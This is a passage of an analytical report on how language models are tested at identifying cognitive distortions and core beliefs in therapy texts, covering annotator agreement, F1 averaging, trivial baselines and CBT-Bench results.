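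Tauscher and colleagues also expressed the annotators' agreement as an F1 score, which let them compare the annotators with BERT, a small language model they had trained on the labelled messages. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with recall. Recall is the share of the labels in the key that the annotator or model being scored also found.

| Label | Annotators with each other | BERT with the answer key |
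|---|---|---|
| Any distortion | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Jumping to conclusions | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Catastrophizing | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Overgeneralizing | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Should statements | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Mental filtering | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Sage and colleagues take the top row to suggest that models may already be close to the limit set by the labels. A better model could then score only slightly higher, because much of the remaining error comes from disagreement between the annotators. Models still had a good deal to learn about should statements and overgeneralizing, probably because the dataset had few examples of either.

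The match on "any distortion" doesn't show that BERT is as good as a clinician. It learned from these two annotators' labels, and messages from the same client could appear in both its training and test data. The two columns also don't cover quite the same messages, because only some had labels from both annotators. 0.63 is not a high standard, although a score far above it on this answer key would be suspicious.

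### Settling disagreements

An answer key normally needs one final answer per text, so disagreements between annotators have to be resolved. Shreevastava and Foltz had their annotators discuss disagreements until they reached a consensus. Qi and colleagues did the same, but sent posts that remained in dispute to a licensed psychologist with over five years of clinical experience. Both methods produce a complete key, but the final labels don't show whether the annotators initially disagreed. Discussion can also resolve disagreements only on texts that two annotators read, which in SocialCD-3K were a random fifth of the data.

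Some teams drop the disputed texts instead. For *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection* (2025), ten Korean psychologists worked in pairs to check the labels of 5,000 KoACD texts. The researchers removed every text with a disagreement and kept 4,510. The loss was about 10%, far less than it would be for Therapist Q&A. But the psychologists were checking existing labels, which is easier than choosing them, and language models had rewritten the texts for clarity.

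Dropping the texts that annotators disagree on makes a test cleaner, because when a model gets one of the remaining texts wrong, the mistake is more likely to be the model's than the answer key's. But the disputed texts aren't a random sample. "Either she says hello or we aren't friends" would probably stay in, while "She ignored me because I'm boring" might well be dropped, because one annotator calls it mind reading and the other personalization. Clients often say things like the second. If Shreevastava and Foltz had kept only the messages on which both annotators chose the same dominant label, about 246 of the 730 would have remained, and even a score of 95% on those wouldn't show how a model handles the other two-thirds.

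A tester who keeps every annotator's original labels can report separate scores for the texts the annotators agreed on and those they disagreed on. For the disputed texts, the tester could accept either annotator's answer or check whether the model gives both.

### Letting GPT-4 write the key

Sharma and colleagues tried to get around human disagreement by having language models relabel Therapist Q&A. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each at two temperatures (a setting for how random the output is) and with two prompts. One prompt allowed any number of labels, while the other asked for a dominant distortion and at most one more. They ran every combination five times, for 40 answers per message, and kept a label only if it appeared in at least four of the five runs.

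GPT-4 was fairly consistent across its five runs. At the lower temperature, its Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.78 over the labels. It was most consistent on "no distortion", at 0.93 with the dominant-label prompt, and least consistent on mental filter, at 0.46. GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.52 to 0.54 at the higher temperature. Both models are old and newer ones may be more consistent, but that wouldn't remove the difficulty described next.

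Sharma and colleagues then trained a smaller model, MentalRoBERTa, once on the GPT-4 labels and once on the original human labels. It scored a weighted F1 of 0.56 at picking the dominant label with GPT-4's labels and 0.38 with the human ones. They conclude that consistent labels provide a clearer training signal and help a model generalise.

The first half of that conclusion is plausible. The second half is hard to judge, because each version of the model was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on. The higher score means GPT-4's labels are easier to predict from the text, but labels can be predictable without being right. If a key marked every message containing the word "should" as a should statement, a small model could learn it almost perfectly. The filtering may also have raised the score. Sharma and colleagues removed messages on which the runs had varied too much, between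 6% and 25% of the dataset depending on the model and temperature. They removed the same messages from the human-labelled version, so the comparison was even in that respect, but they used GPT's uncertainty to decide which messages were too ambiguous to keep.

One message shows that a model can answer consistently and still be wrong. A mother writes that her five-year-old daughter has asked to see a doctor because she hears voices, and that the girl thought someone had called her stupid during a reading circle at school. GPT-4 included personalization in 19 of its 20 answers, while GPT-4o answered "no distortion" in 18 of 20. They can't both be right, but with the dominant-label prompt, both answers would pass the four-out-of-five rule and go into an answer key.

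The two models also differed across the whole dataset of 2,530 messages. At the lower temperature and with the dominant-label prompt, GPT-4 labelled 959 messages "emotional reasoning", while GPT-4o labelled 296 that way. GPT-4 used "labelling" for 53 messages and GPT-4o used it for 347. If testers used GPT-4's answer key, a model that labels messages as GPT-4 does would have an advantage over one that labels them as GPT-4o does, regardless of how a therapist would judge either model.

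Sharma and colleagues did ask experts to compare the two sets of labels. They showed two clinicians and a psychology researcher 101 messages for which GPT-4's labels and the human labels had nothing in common, without saying which labels were which. All three experts split their choices about evenly between the two sources. One rejected both in 45% of cases, compared with 5% and 9% for the other two. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.20. The experts would probably have agreed more often on the rest of the dataset, because the sample contained only messages that were already in dispute. Still, as Sharma and colleagues say, the check could neither confirm nor refute either set of labels.

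Their explanation is that many of the messages describe events and feelings without stating a thought. In one, a young woman writes about four years of physical and mental abuse in her marriage and being told constantly that she is good for nothing. The label in the human key is overgeneralization, while GPT-4 chose emotional reasoning and all-or-nothing thinking. In the passage that Sharma and colleagues print, she reports what others have said and done to her, and it is hard to find a distorted thought of her own. Only she could say what she thinks about this, so more annotators or more runs of GPT-4 won't reveal it.

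### Comparing scores across datasets

Relabelling a dataset changes how common each label is, and that alone can move a model's score. Sharma and colleagues propose a correction modelled on kappa. They work out the score that a model would get by guessing labels at random in proportion to their frequency. For weighted F1 with one label per text, this is the sum of the squared frequencies. Then they put it into the kappa formula in place of chance agreement:

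kappa_F1 = (F1 − F1_random) / (1 − F1_random)

If half of the texts in a dataset are distorted, guessing gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so a model that scores 0.75 for telling distorted from undistorted texts has a corrected score of 0.50. If 80% of the texts are distorted, guessing gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the corrected score for the same 0.75 is 0.22.

When assigning several labels, MentalRoBERTa had an F1 score of 0.548 with one set of GPT-4 labels and 0.332 with the human labels. Guessing would give 0.325 and 0.202. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 0.33 and 0.16, so label frequencies don't fully explain the advantage of the GPT-4 labels. Anyone who uses the corrected score should recompute it from the F1 scores, because some of the published values don't match the formula. For example, an F1 score of 0.604 with a guessing level of 0.204 should give 0.50, but Sharma and colleagues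 report 0.446.

The correction accounts for guessing, but not for differences in the texts, the list of distortions or the quality of the labels. A corrected score of 0.3 might be close to the best any model can do on Therapist Q&A, where the labels are so disputed, but would leave a lot of room for improvement on SocialCD-3K, where annotators agreed much better.

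## Scoring a model's distortion labels

Most distortion tests score a model's labels against the answer key using F1, which balances missed labels against false ones. But researchers average F1 over the distortion types in three ways, and some published scores are no higher than a program could get without reading the texts.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that 50 messages in a test contain mind reading according to the answer key. Precision is the share of the model's mind-reading labels that are right, and recall is the share of the 50 that the model finds. A model that labels a single message, correctly, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 2%. The ordinary average of the two is 51%, which is far too kind to a model that missed 49 messages. F1 is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure:

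F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × correct / (assigned + in the key)

Here that gives 2 × 1 / (1 + 50), or about 4%.

Plain accuracy would be a poor measure because most texts lack most labels. In CBT-CD, the distortion test in CBT-Bench, a model that assigned no labels would get three-quarters of the yes-or-no decisions right.

### Micro, macro and weighted averages

Each distortion type has its own F1 score, so a tester who wants one number has to combine them. In the example below, a test has ten messages and three distortion types, and some messages contain two distortions while others contain none. The model misses some of the mind reading and labels almost every message as personalization.

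| Distortion | In the key | Assigned | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind reading | 6 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Personalization | 3 | 9 | 3 | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| Should statements | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All labels | 10 | 14 | 7 | 50% | 70% | 58% |

- **Macro F1** is the plain average of the three F1 scores: (80 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 43%.
- **Weighted F1** counts each type in proportion to its frequency in the key: (6 × 80 + 3 × 50 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 63%.
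- **Micro F1** ignores the types and pools the counts, as in the bottom row: 2 × 7 / (14 + 10) = 58%.

Macro F1 suits a tester who cares about rare distortions as much as common ones. But it is noisy, since a single "should" statement determines a third of the score here. Micro F1 suits a tool that shows its labels to a therapist, because every wrong label wastes the same amount of the therapist's time whatever its type. Weighted F1 makes sense if the test has roughly the same mix of distortions as the clients the tool is for. It can hide a complete failure on a rare type, and it penalizes overuse of a label only lightly. The six false personalization labels in the example lower only the score for personalization, which has three-tenths of the weight.

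Weighted F1 can also be lower than both weighted precision and weighted recall, which can make published tables look wrong. In the example, weighted precision and weighted recall are both 70%, but weighted F1 is 63%. This happens because weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels. Low recall reduces the score for mind reading and low precision reduces it for personalization, and one label's strength doesn't make up for the other's weakness. A gap like this means that the model uses some labels too rarely and others too often.

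### Assigning every label to every text

A useful check on any F1 score is to compare it with the score of a program that assigns every label to every text. This program never misses a label, so its recall is 100%. If a share q of the texts have a given label, the program's precision for that label is q, and its F1 is 2q / (1 + q).

Now let p be the average of q over all the labels, which is the same as the average share of the labels that a text has. With N texts and K possible labels, the program assigns NK labels, and pNK of them are right. Its micro F1 is therefore

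2pNK / (NK + pNK) = 2p / (1 + p)

Its weighted F1 is at least as high, because the program does best on the most common labels, which also get the most weight. Weighting each label's F1 by its frequency gives the average of 2q² / (1 + q) over the labels, divided by p. This curve bends upwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average can't be lower than its value at the average frequency, 2p² / (1 + p). Dividing by p gives 2p / (1 + p) as the minimum. For macro F1 the inequality is reversed, so 2p / (1 + p) is the maximum.

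Texts in CBT-CD have an average of 2.5 of the ten labels, so p is 0.25 and the program's weighted F1 is at least 0.5 / 1.25, or 40%. Zhang and colleagues don't report this baseline, but they publish the label counts, which range from 65 texts with all-or-nothing thinking to 21 with mental filter. Those counts give exact F1 scores of 43.1% weighted, 40.3% micro and 39.7% macro.

### Scores on CBT-CD

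The table sets the 2024 results beside two trivial programs, whose scores come from the same label counts. All figures are weighted averages.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 51.1% | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B | 43.8% | 56.4% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.9% | 51.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 52.0% | 43.9% |
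| Llama-3.1-405B | 49.4% | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| *Every label on every text* | 28.1% | 100% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.5% | 47.2% | 40.1% |
| *Three random labels per text* | 28% | 30% | 28% |

One model scored below the every-label program, and the best model beat it by about two points. But the models' prompt said that each patient may have up to three distortions, and the program breaks that rule by assigning all ten. Among programs that follow the rule, assigning three random labels scores about 28%, and always assigning the three most common scores 22.6%. Every model did much better than both, so they did learn something from the texts. A therapist would surely also rather have GPT-4o's two or three suggestions than a list of all ten distortions, but weighted F1 barely reflects this difference, even though GPT-4o's precision was twice that of the every-label program.

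The kappa-style correction that Sharma and colleagues propose doesn't solve this. With a guessing level of about 28% on CBT-CD, the corrected scores are 0.22 for GPT-4o, 0.29 for the human experts and 0.21 for the every-label program.

GPT-4o had higher precision and higher recall than the experts, yet its F1 was five points lower. The worked example showed the same effect. The experts' F1 is almost exactly midway between their precision and recall, which can only happen if the two nearly match for most labels. So the experts must have used each label about as often as it appears in the key. GPT-4o's F1 is ten points below the midpoint, so it overused some labels and underused others. Some of its deficit may therefore come from how readily it applies each label, which a few examples in the prompt might correct without improving its understanding of clients.

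All six models did badly on mental filter, magnification and overgeneralization. Zhang and colleagues also looked at individual errors by Llama-3.1-405B. In one clear mistake, the model missed the should statement in a client's thought, "I should be able to control others around me". Another client believed that there was a right way and a wrong way to go through a hard time, and that they were doing it the wrong way. The model called this all-or-nothing thinking and was marked wrong. Its answer fits CBT-Bench's own definition of that distortion, so it looks defensible, at least to someone who has only the text.

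Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that larger models don't understand clients' thinking any better. The smallest model scored highest, but the six scores are within about five points of each other, and 146 texts are too few to rank models that close together.

Later scores on CBT-CD are scarce. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama-3-8B on synthetic therapy conversations and used CBT-CD as one of their tests. The original model had a macro F1 of 30%, the best trained version reached 35%, and the specialised model MentaLLaMA scored 14%. Vu and colleagues describe the gains in distortion detection as robust, but the every-label program gets 39.7% on the same measure. Because these are macro scores, they aren't comparable with the 2024 results. There seem to be no published CBT-CD scores for the strongest models of 2026, so all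 of these figures are poor evidence of what the best current models can do.

### Prompts that split the reasoning into stages

Much of the work on raising scores has gone into better prompts. Chen, Lu and Wang (2023), in *Empowering Psychotherapy with Large Language Models*, introduced Diagnosis of Thought, which takes a model through three stages before it names a distortion. The client whom Maya passed in the corridor shows how it works:

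1. **Subjectivity assessment** separates facts from thoughts. Maya walked past, and the rest is the client's interpretation.
2. **Contrastive reasoning** sets out the reasoning that supports the thought and the reasoning that contradicts it. Maya didn't stop, but she may have been late for a meeting.
3. **Schema analysis** asks why the client reasons this way, which might be a general expectation that people find them dull.

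The model then decides whether the message contains a distortion and, if so, which type. Chen and colleagues tested this approach on Therapist Q&A and compared it with asking the model directly and with giving it a general instruction to reason step by step.

| Model and prompt | Distorted or not (F1) | Type (weighted F1) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), direct | 73.5% | 19.2% |
| ChatGPT, step by step | 77.1% | 20.2% |
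| ChatGPT, Diagnosis of Thought | 81.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4, direct | 83.0% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 82.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4, Diagnosis of Thought | 82.8% | 34.6% |

The first column also needs a baseline. Chen and colleagues count 63.1% of the messages as distorted. If the F1 is for the distorted class, as is usual, a program that always answers "distorted" gets an F1 of 2 × 0.631 / 1.631, or 77.4%. ChatGPT scored below that baseline with the first two prompts and above it with Diagnosis of Thought. The classifier that Shreevastava and Foltz trained on the dataset also scored below that baseline, at 75.0%.

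Adding the stages one at a time showed that separating facts from thoughts accounted for most of ChatGPT's improvement in detecting distortion, raising the score from 73.5% to 79.6%. That stage did not help it name the type of distortion, and schema analysis brought the largest gain there. GPT-4 hardly benefited from the stages. Its score for naming the type rose by 0.8 points, less than the run-to-run standard deviation of 1.4 points, and its detection score fell slightly. GPT-4 may already have been making these distinctions unprompted, or its scores may have reached the limit set by annotators who seldom agreed on the labels. Chen and colleagues add that the messages may have been in its training data, since they are public.

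A model's reasoning may be more useful than its labels. Psychotherapy professionals read GPT-4's three stages of reasoning for 100 messages and judged no more than 5% of the answers at any stage unreasonable. They rated between 69.5% and 84.5% of the answers at each stage correct and comprehensive. GPT-4's labels scored 34.6% on the same kind of messages. Some of the professionals' ratings may be generous, because judging an explanation is easier than producing one. Even so, a tester who sees only the final label can't tell a bad analysis from a good one that led to a disputed label.

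*Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection* extends the staged approach. GPT-4 first splits a message into emotion, logic and behaviour. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then each propose distortions, quote the passage for each one and rate how prominent it is. A small trained network weighs the proposals and picks one type. The weighted F1 on Therapist Q&A was 39.4%, compared with 34.0% for the same network without the three-way split and the prominence ratings. The three language models scored between 31.8% and 34.8% when they named the type themselves.

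The paper also compares its 39.4% to the 34.6% for GPT-4 with Diagnosis of Thought, but the tests weren't the same. The newer system used only the 1,597 distorted messages. It was tested on 161 of them in each of ten random splits, and its scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across the splits.

Its intermediate results show that naming one type is hard because the language models can usually find a reading that matches the key, along with several others. On the Korean texts from KoACD, the models made nearly 12 proposals per text, and the key's label was among them 91% of the time. Random proposals would have included it about 70% of the time. The final system chose the key's label only about half the time.

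### Training on the answer key's own data

Training on labelled examples has raised scores far more than any prompt. Qi and colleagues compared the two approaches on SocialCD-3K, their set of Chinese social media posts. They trained BERT on 2,725 posts and tested both approaches on the other 682.

| Model | Method | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Trained on 2,725 posts | 76.1% | 70.1% |
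| Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B | Trained on 2,725 posts | 73.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | Trained on 2,725 posts | 72.2% | 65.5% |
| GLM-4 | Prompt with definitions and examples | 44.6% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | Prompt with definitions | 40.4% | 28.6% |
| GLM-4 | Prompt only | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompt only | 12.1% | 8.8% |

The table shows each model's best result for the method. All of these models are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better from a prompt alone.

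Of the 3,407 posts, 1,961 have the label "labelling". A program that gave every post that label would have a micro F1 of about 53%, higher than any of the prompted models. This estimate uses the published counts, which imply 1.17 labels per post. A note to the table of counts gives 1.71, perhaps with two digits swapped, and using that figure would lower the program's score to about 42%. BERT could learn from its training posts that "labelling" is the most common label on this blog, an advantage the prompted models didn't have.

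BERT also learned how these annotators use the rarer labels, since its macro F1 is 70.1% and the one-label program's is only 6%. These scores don't show whether it learned to follow the writers' reasoning, which depends on how well surface cues alone predict the labels.

The prompted models' main fault was assigning too many labels. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 found 60% of the labels in the key, but only 17% of its own labels were right. That works out to about four labels per post, compared with just over one in the key. GPT-4's precision was nearly the same whether it was asked to act as a psychologist (17.3%) or not (17.1%), which doesn't support Qi and colleagues' suggestion that the role made it overvigilant.

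Definitions and examples helped GLM-4 mostly by making it more selective. Its precision doubled from 21% to 42%, while its recall barely changed. Macro F1 rose by only three or four points, so the model didn't get much better at the rarer distortions. In prompts without definitions, five examples per type gave lower scores than two.

A classifier trained on text from one source can fail on text from another. In *Signs of Struggle* (2025), a study of posts by Dutch adolescents, only models trained on posts from the same source as the test posts did better than random guessing. A tester who reads that a classifier scored 76% should therefore check whether its training and test texts came from the same source.

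Giving the same model more context can also help. Lybarger and colleagues gained five points by adding the conversation history. Their scores with and without the history were both above the 63% agreement between annotators in the closely related study by Tauscher and colleagues. The scores were probably averaged differently in the two studies, so the gain is easier to interpret than either score.

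### What to report with a score

A reader first needs to know the task and the averaging method. *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders* (2026) shows how much these affect the score. One of its models, RoBERTa, had an F1 of 75% at telling distorted from undistorted texts, but the same predictions on the same texts gave a macro F1 of 7% to 8% for naming the types. Macro F1 had been 25% to 29% on the development set, which researchers use while building a model, so a report should also say which texts were scored.

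Scores for each label should be reported beside the average, because they can vary widely. *Interpretable Recognition of Cognitive Distortions in Natural Language Texts* (2025) reports a macro F1 of 38% on the Therapist Q&A messages, but in one split the scores for individual distortions ranged from 0% to 57%. The three-model system described above reached 61% for mind reading and 16% each for emotional reasoning and all-or-nothing thinking. A developer could reasonably use the mind reading label in a product and leave out the other two. Precision and recall for each label are more informative still, because they show whether the model overuses the label or misses it.

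The report should also include the best score a program can get without reading the texts. No fixed answer beats assigning every label on macro and weighted F1, but assigning only a few common labels can score higher on micro F1. In the conversations from *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, emotional reasoning makes up 36.9% of all labels. Based on the published totals, giving every passage only that label would yield a micro F1 of about 47%, compared with about 36% for giving every passage all eight labels. If the prompt limits the number of labels, the report should include a baseline that stays within the limit.

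A human reference score shows how much room there is above the baseline. On CBT-CD, experts score only six points higher than the program that assigns every label, which leaves little room for a model to show progress. For a fair comparison, the experts need the same instructions as the model, and their scores need to be averaged and broken down by label in the same way. A model could still outscore the experts, because it could learn the habits of the annotators who made the answer key better than a new expert does.

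Finally, a score needs a margin of error. If F1 behaved like a simple percentage, a score of 44% on 146 texts would have a 95% margin of about eight points either way:

1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 146) ≈ 0.08

F1 isn't a simple percentage, so the bootstrap is a better method for estimating its margin of error. The tester draws 146 texts at random from the test, allowing repeats, recalculates F1, and does this a few thousand times. The margin is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Running a model repeatedly on the same texts doesn't replace this, because it measures only how much the model's answers vary, not how much the score depends on the choice of texts.

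Scores on single labels are far less certain. Mental filter occurs in 21 of the CBT-CD texts, and a model that finds half of them has a margin of about 21 points on its recall. To compare two models, the tester should draw the same texts for both each time and calculate the difference in F1. This difference usually has a smaller margin than either score because both models are scored on the same hard texts. Cutting the margin on one model's score from eight points to two would take 16 times as many texts, or about 2,300, each labelled by experts.

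## Testing core-belief identification

Clients often voice distorted thoughts outright but seldom state the core belief underneath. A therapist usually needs several questions, and often several sessions, to work it out. In two CBT-Bench tests, a language model has to name the belief from a few sentences.

### How a therapist finds a core belief

Suppose a therapist uses the downward arrow technique with the client whom Maya passed in the corridor. The client says that Maya finds them boring, and the therapist asks what it would mean if that were true. The client says, "Everyone else will lose interest in me too." The therapist asks what that would mean, and the client replies, "That there's nothing in me to love." This points to the core belief "unlovable". Another client might start with the same sentence about Maya and end with "I can't even manage a chat in a corridor", which is closer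 to "helpless".

One chain of questions gives the therapist only a hypothesis, so the therapist also compares situations. Zhang and colleagues reprint an example from Judith Beck's textbook, in which a man named Abe has lost his job and gone through a divorce. When Abe thinks about his bills, he wonders, "What if I run out of money?" When he considers asking his son for help with his CV, he thinks he should be able to do it on his own. When he remembers his boss criticising him, he thinks he should have tried harder. These thoughts seem to have little in common, but to Abe they all mean "I'm a failure." Someone who knew only about the bills might guess that Abe feels vulnerable, or that he is short of money.

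A wrong guess about what a client believes can send therapy in the wrong direction. *CCDWIKI* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a client who is anxious because a partner replied late. If the client thinks "I am unlovable", the therapist works on the client's sense of self-worth. If the client thinks something terrible has happened to the partner, the therapist helps the client test that prediction.

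Human trainees sometimes have to name a belief from a short description. The Beck Institute's *Test Your Knowledge of Evidence-Based CBT Interventions* describes James, a 72-year-old who sees only failures when he looks back on his life. Trainees must then identify the category of core belief he is "most likely" to have. But the description covers a pattern over many years and mentions that James has often viewed himself as incompetent, which nearly states the answer. A CBT-Bench item usually covers one episode, and its answer key marks beliefs as correct or incorrect, not as more or less likely.

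### What CBT-PC and CBT-FC ask

CBT-PC has 184 texts and three possible labels: helpless, unlovable and worthless. CBT-FC has 112 texts and splits these three groups into nineteen narrower beliefs: nine under helpless (such as "I am trapped"), six under unlovable (such as "I am bound to be abandoned") and four under worthless (such as "I am immoral"). The nineteen beliefs are a closed list from Judith Beck's textbook. *PATIENT-Ψ* (2024) uses the same list to give simulated patients their beliefs.

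Six CBT experts made the items from Therapist Q&A messages. From each message, they took a passage that described a situation and the writer's thoughts. If the passage lacked detail, they could invent a situation or thoughts to add. They then labelled the beliefs, and a further round of checking removed weak items.

Letting the experts add details was practical, since many of the messages describe events without stating a thought. But an expert who invents a thought and then labels it is describing an imaginary client, and may well have written the thought with a belief in mind. The published examples don't mark which details are imagined, and some state the belief almost word for word. In one CBT-PC text, the client's thoughts include "I am unlovable", and "unlovable" is one of the labels in the answer key, so a model can get that label right without inferring anything.

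The experts could assign up to three narrow beliefs within each group, so a CBT-FC text has at most nine labels. An expert who saw four kinds of helplessness had to leave one out, and a model that named the fourth would lose marks. The limit had no effect in CBT-PC, which has only three labels.

### One item worked through

In one CBT-FC item, a husband says that his relationship has always been in trouble because his wife is suspicious by nature. He thinks this is all her fault and that their problems would disappear if she stopped being suspicious. He believes he can do nothing because she is the one who needs to change. The answer key lists three core beliefs: "I am incompetent", "I am powerless, weak, vulnerable" and "I am a victim".

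"Powerless" fits his claim that he can do nothing, and "victim" fits the way he blames his wife. "Incompetent" is harder to explain, because he doesn't say he is bad at anything. Perhaps the annotator reasoned that a man who can't repair his marriage feels inadequate. "I am trapped" seems at least as plausible. He may also have no negative belief about himself, only a low opinion of his wife. A therapist could ask what it would mean about him if she never changed, but the annotator had to choose labels without his answer.

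The list also has a separate label, "I am helpless", which is hard to tell apart from "I am powerless, weak, vulnerable". A model that answers "powerless" and "victim" gets two of the three labels and adds no wrong ones, so its F1 on this text is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 80%. If it answers "helpless" and "victim" instead, its F1 is 40%. Probably few therapists would treat the husband differently because of that choice of word.

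In some texts, the client may not have a distorted belief at all. In one CBT-PC item, someone can't afford to move out and keeps missing work because the bruises on their face are hard to hide. They think they need more money before they can leave and that nobody must find out. The answer key lists the core beliefs as "helpless" and "unlovable". The passage doesn't mention love, and the lack of money and the danger are facts about the person's situation. A therapist would need to deal with the danger before exploring whether the client also sees themselves as helpless.

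### What the scores can show

The table gives the 2024 results as weighted averages. Two new experts labelled the texts to provide the human reference score. The baseline is the program introduced above for distortions, which assigns every label to every text. Its score follows from the published label counts.

| System | CBT-PC F1 | CBT-PC precision | CBT-PC recall | CBT-FC F1 | CBT-FC precision | CBT-FC recall |
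|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.5% | 75.2% | 93.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 79.5% | 82.9% | 51.5% | 45.4% | 63.3% |
| *Every label on every text* | 79.3% | 67.9% | 100% | 37.6% | 23.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 56.7% | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| Human experts | 77.6% | 76.0% | 79.4% | 54.6% | 53.0% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.8% | 82.6% | 72.7% | 55.4% | 62.0% | 56.6% |
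| Llama-3.1-405B | 75.3% | 85.3% | 70.1% | 58.2% | 53.1% | 68.7% |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B | 72.5% | 78.8% | 75.0% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 59.7% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average of 1.9 labels per text in CBT-PC. With three possible labels, p is about 0.63, and the formula 2p / (1 + p) gives the program a weighted F1 of at least 77.6%, the same as the experts' score. A more precise average is 1.87 (344 labels across 184 texts), which lowers the minimum to 76.8%. The program's actual score is higher, at 79.3%, mainly because 162 of the 184 texts have the label "helpless".

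A program that never reads the texts therefore beats the experts and four of the six models on CBT-PC. It does so within the rules of the test, because the prompt allows multiple beliefs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models understand clients' thinking about as well as experts or even better, and three models did outscore the experts here. But the experts surely know more about core beliefs than the program does. If the F1 score doesn't reflect that difference, matching the experts' score is poor evidence that a model understands clients' thinking.

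The best model, Llama-3.1-8B, did well by assigning labels liberally. It found 94% of the labels in the answer key but had the lowest precision of the six models. All three large models had higher precision than the three small ones. A model can achieve high precision by assigning labels cautiously as well as by skill, so this doesn't prove that the large models understood more. But it weakens the argument that small models understand clients just as well, which rests partly on their high F1 scores on CBT-PC.

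CBT-FC is a better test in this respect. A program that assigns all nineteen labels would score 37.6%, calculated from the label counts, because the average example has 3.8 labels. It would also break the prompt's limit of nine beliefs. A program that always assigns the nine most common beliefs would score only 28.0%. All six models beat both programs, and the experts score 17 points above the better program, so there is room for a model to show skill.

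All three large models scored higher than all three small ones on CBT-FC, and slightly higher than the experts. With only 112 texts, a score near 55% has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, so the lead over the experts could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that the best models of 2024 agreed with this key about as well as two new experts did, though neither group agreed with it very well.

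For CBT-PC, balanced accuracy would be more informative than F1. It averages a model's accuracy on texts that have a label and its accuracy on texts that don't. A program that assigns every label scores 50%, as does one that assigns none. Even so, only 22 texts lack the label "helpless", so the test can barely detect whether a model assigns it too often. "Worthless" is a better guide, because 81 texts have the label and 103 don't.

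Some errors also matter far more than others. One CBT-FC client, who has recovered from cancer, thinks "I am a waste of space" and "Maybe cancer should have killed me." Llama-3.1-405B missed the label "I don't deserve to live" for this text. Only eight texts have that label, so a model could miss all eight with very little effect on its average score. A tester should report results for this label separately and would need many more examples of it.

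Vu and colleagues also gave both belief tests to their seven trained versions of Llama-3-8B. On macro average, the measure they report, the original model scored 69% on CBT-PC and 43% on CBT-FC, while the every-label program gets 75.2% and 32.2%. The trained versions scored between 67% and 74% on CBT-PC. Vu and colleagues call this a robust gain, although no version reached the program's score. On CBT-FC, the trained versions scored between 31% and 37%, all below the original model.

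Vu and colleagues explain the drop as a deliberate trade-off in which the trained models avoid raising deep beliefs so as not to overwhelm the client. That would make sense in a conversation, but CBT-FC is a multiple-choice test with no client present. The training may instead have made the models worse at choosing from a long list.

Newer models may have seen the labelled belief texts during training. According to the *CBT-Bench Dataset* page, the developers offer these texts for download, though they withhold the answers to the exam questions. Anyone who tests a 2026 model on CBT-PC or CBT-FC should also test it on some new texts and check whether its score falls.

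### How well clinicians agree about beliefs

*How reliable are case formulations?* (Flinn, Braham and das Nair, 2014) reviewed 18 studies of agreement between clinicians, six of them on cognitive formulations. Clinicians generally agreed more about a client's visible difficulties than about the beliefs behind them.

In one of these studies, from 1995, Persons, Mooney and Padesky had 46 participants list two clients' problems and rate how relevant various underlying beliefs were. Depending on the belief, reliability for a single judge ranged from 0.07 to 0.70, where 0 means the ratings are no more consistent than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Participants didn't always agree even on the visible problems. For one client, the share who listed a given problem ranged from 13% to 98%.

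Persons and Bertagnolli (1999), in *Inter-rater reliability of cognitive-behavioral case formulations of depression*, asked therapists to identify the overt problems and rate the underlying beliefs of three depressed women from recordings of their first interviews. The therapists identified 67% of the problems. Their belief ratings had a mean reliability of 0.37 for single judges and 0.72 when five judges' ratings were averaged. Giving the therapists a specific situation to consider didn't improve agreement, so vague instructions were probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

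Averaging helps because individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k judges from the reliability r of one:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.37 and k = 5, R is 0.75, close to the observed 0.72. To reach 0.90, a tester would need about fifteen judges. The formula predicts only how consistent the average would be, not whether it would be correct, because therapists who share a mistaken assumption can agree on the wrong belief.

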